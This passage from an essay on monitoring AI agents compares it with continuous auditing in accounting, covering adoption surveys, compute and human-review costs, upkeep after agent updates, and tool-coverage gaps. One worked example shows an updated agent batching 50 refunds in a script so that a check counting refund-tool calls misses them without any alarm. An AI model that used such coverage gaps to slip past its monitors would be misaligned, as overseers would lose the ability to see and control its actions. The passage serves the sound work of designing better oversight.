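The IMA survey supports this argument. Gonzalez and colleagues asked companies why they had no continuous auditing, allowing several answers. Only 17% cited a lack of money, 20% a lack of expertise and 15% a lack of technology, while 76% said they had not looked into it yet. The financial crisis was not the main reason either, since 87% said recent economic events had not affected their plans at all. Most companies had not got far enough to learn the price, though some may have ignored the idea because they assumed it was expensive.

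Pressure from other people seems to help organisations adopt continuous auditing. Gonzalez and colleagues found that it influenced adoption, as did having the right resources. In a survey of 264 heads of internal audit, Eulerich and colleagues found that departments made more use of continuous auditing results in their planning if they worked closely with the board's audit committee and the outside auditor. Surveys like these can't separate cause from effect, because a department with good data may also attract more interest from the board. But AEP's experience also suggests that pressure matters, since its programme grew quickly when it helped with tests that the law already required.

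Internal auditors usually have to pay the start-up costs of continuous auditing from their own budgets, and that is getting harder. According to the Internal Audit Foundation's *Internal audit is being asked to do more with less* (2026), the share of departments reporting budget cuts rose from 11% in 2024 to 19% in 2025.

### What it costs to monitor agents

The computing cost of monitoring an agent varies widely. Anthropic reduced the extra computing for one safety filter to about 1%, whereas Partnership on AI warned that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent. For a company that spends $100,000 a month on computing for its agents, a monitor would cost about $1,000 a month at the lower rate and about $100,000 at the higher one.

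Human review of alerts may cost more than computing. If a monitor sends people 200 alerts a day and each review costs $20, the reviews cost $80,000 over a month of 20 working days. Switching to a monitor that saves $5,000 a month in computing but adds 20 false alarms a day would lose money, because the extra reviews would cost $8,000 a month.

Upkeep is likely to be a bigger problem than it was for accountants, because developers change agents more often than companies change their payment software. Suppose a check counts an agent's refunds by counting its calls to the refund tool. After an update, the agent starts writing short scripts that make 50 refunds in a single call. The check now counts one refund instead of 50. This error triggers no alarm, and the agent may not have violated any norm.

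If the developer makes eight updates a year and each one requires 20 hours of retesting and repairs per check, every check needs 160 hours of upkeep a year. Fifty checks would need 8,000 hours, or the work of nearly five people. Checks on effects, such as the amount of money that left the account, usually still work after an update, which is another reason to prefer them.

New tools can create the same kind of gap as Zelle did at TD Bank. To catch such gaps, a developer can run a daily script that lists every tool in the agents' logs and flags any that no check covers. The script can also report the share of all calls covered by at least one check. At TD Bank, a similar figure for transaction volume would have been 8%. High coverage doesn't mean that the checks are good, but low coverage is so easy to detect that developers have little excuse for it.

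### What language models make cheaper

Language models reduce the work of describing a system. They can read the kinds of manuals and reports that AT&T's developers had to work through by hand. They can also draft a formal rule from a written policy, as AudAgent does, or judge compliance with a norm stated in plain language without a formal rule. Microsoft had trouble combining records in different formats, and language models can help with this by writing the code.

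Testing the rules is still slow. Vasarhelyi admitted that even AT&T's developers had done very little to validate the rules they built into the system. The database queries looked so different from the auditors' equations that it was hard to check one against the other. A language model could explain each query in plain English, but it could also write 500 new rules in an afternoon. If a person needs an hour to test each one, a busy team will be tempted to skip the 500 hours of work.

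A language model can't obtain logs that another company refuses to share, or make a manager read a report, so organisations need contracts and named owners to solve those problems.

Demand for continuous monitoring may be stronger for agents than it was for accounting. A monitor like the one in Claude Code saves users from approving every action, so they have a reason to want it even if they never think about violations. But users notice a false alarm immediately and may never learn of a missed violation, so they will tend to prefer a monitor that rarely interrupts them. Demand for a monitor that catches violations has to come from the people who would bear the loss, such as the owners of servers an agent might break into, or from a regulator acting for them. Services Australia had good reason to want better monitoring of OpenAI's agents, but it wasn't a customer and had no say in what OpenAI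 spent on monitoring.
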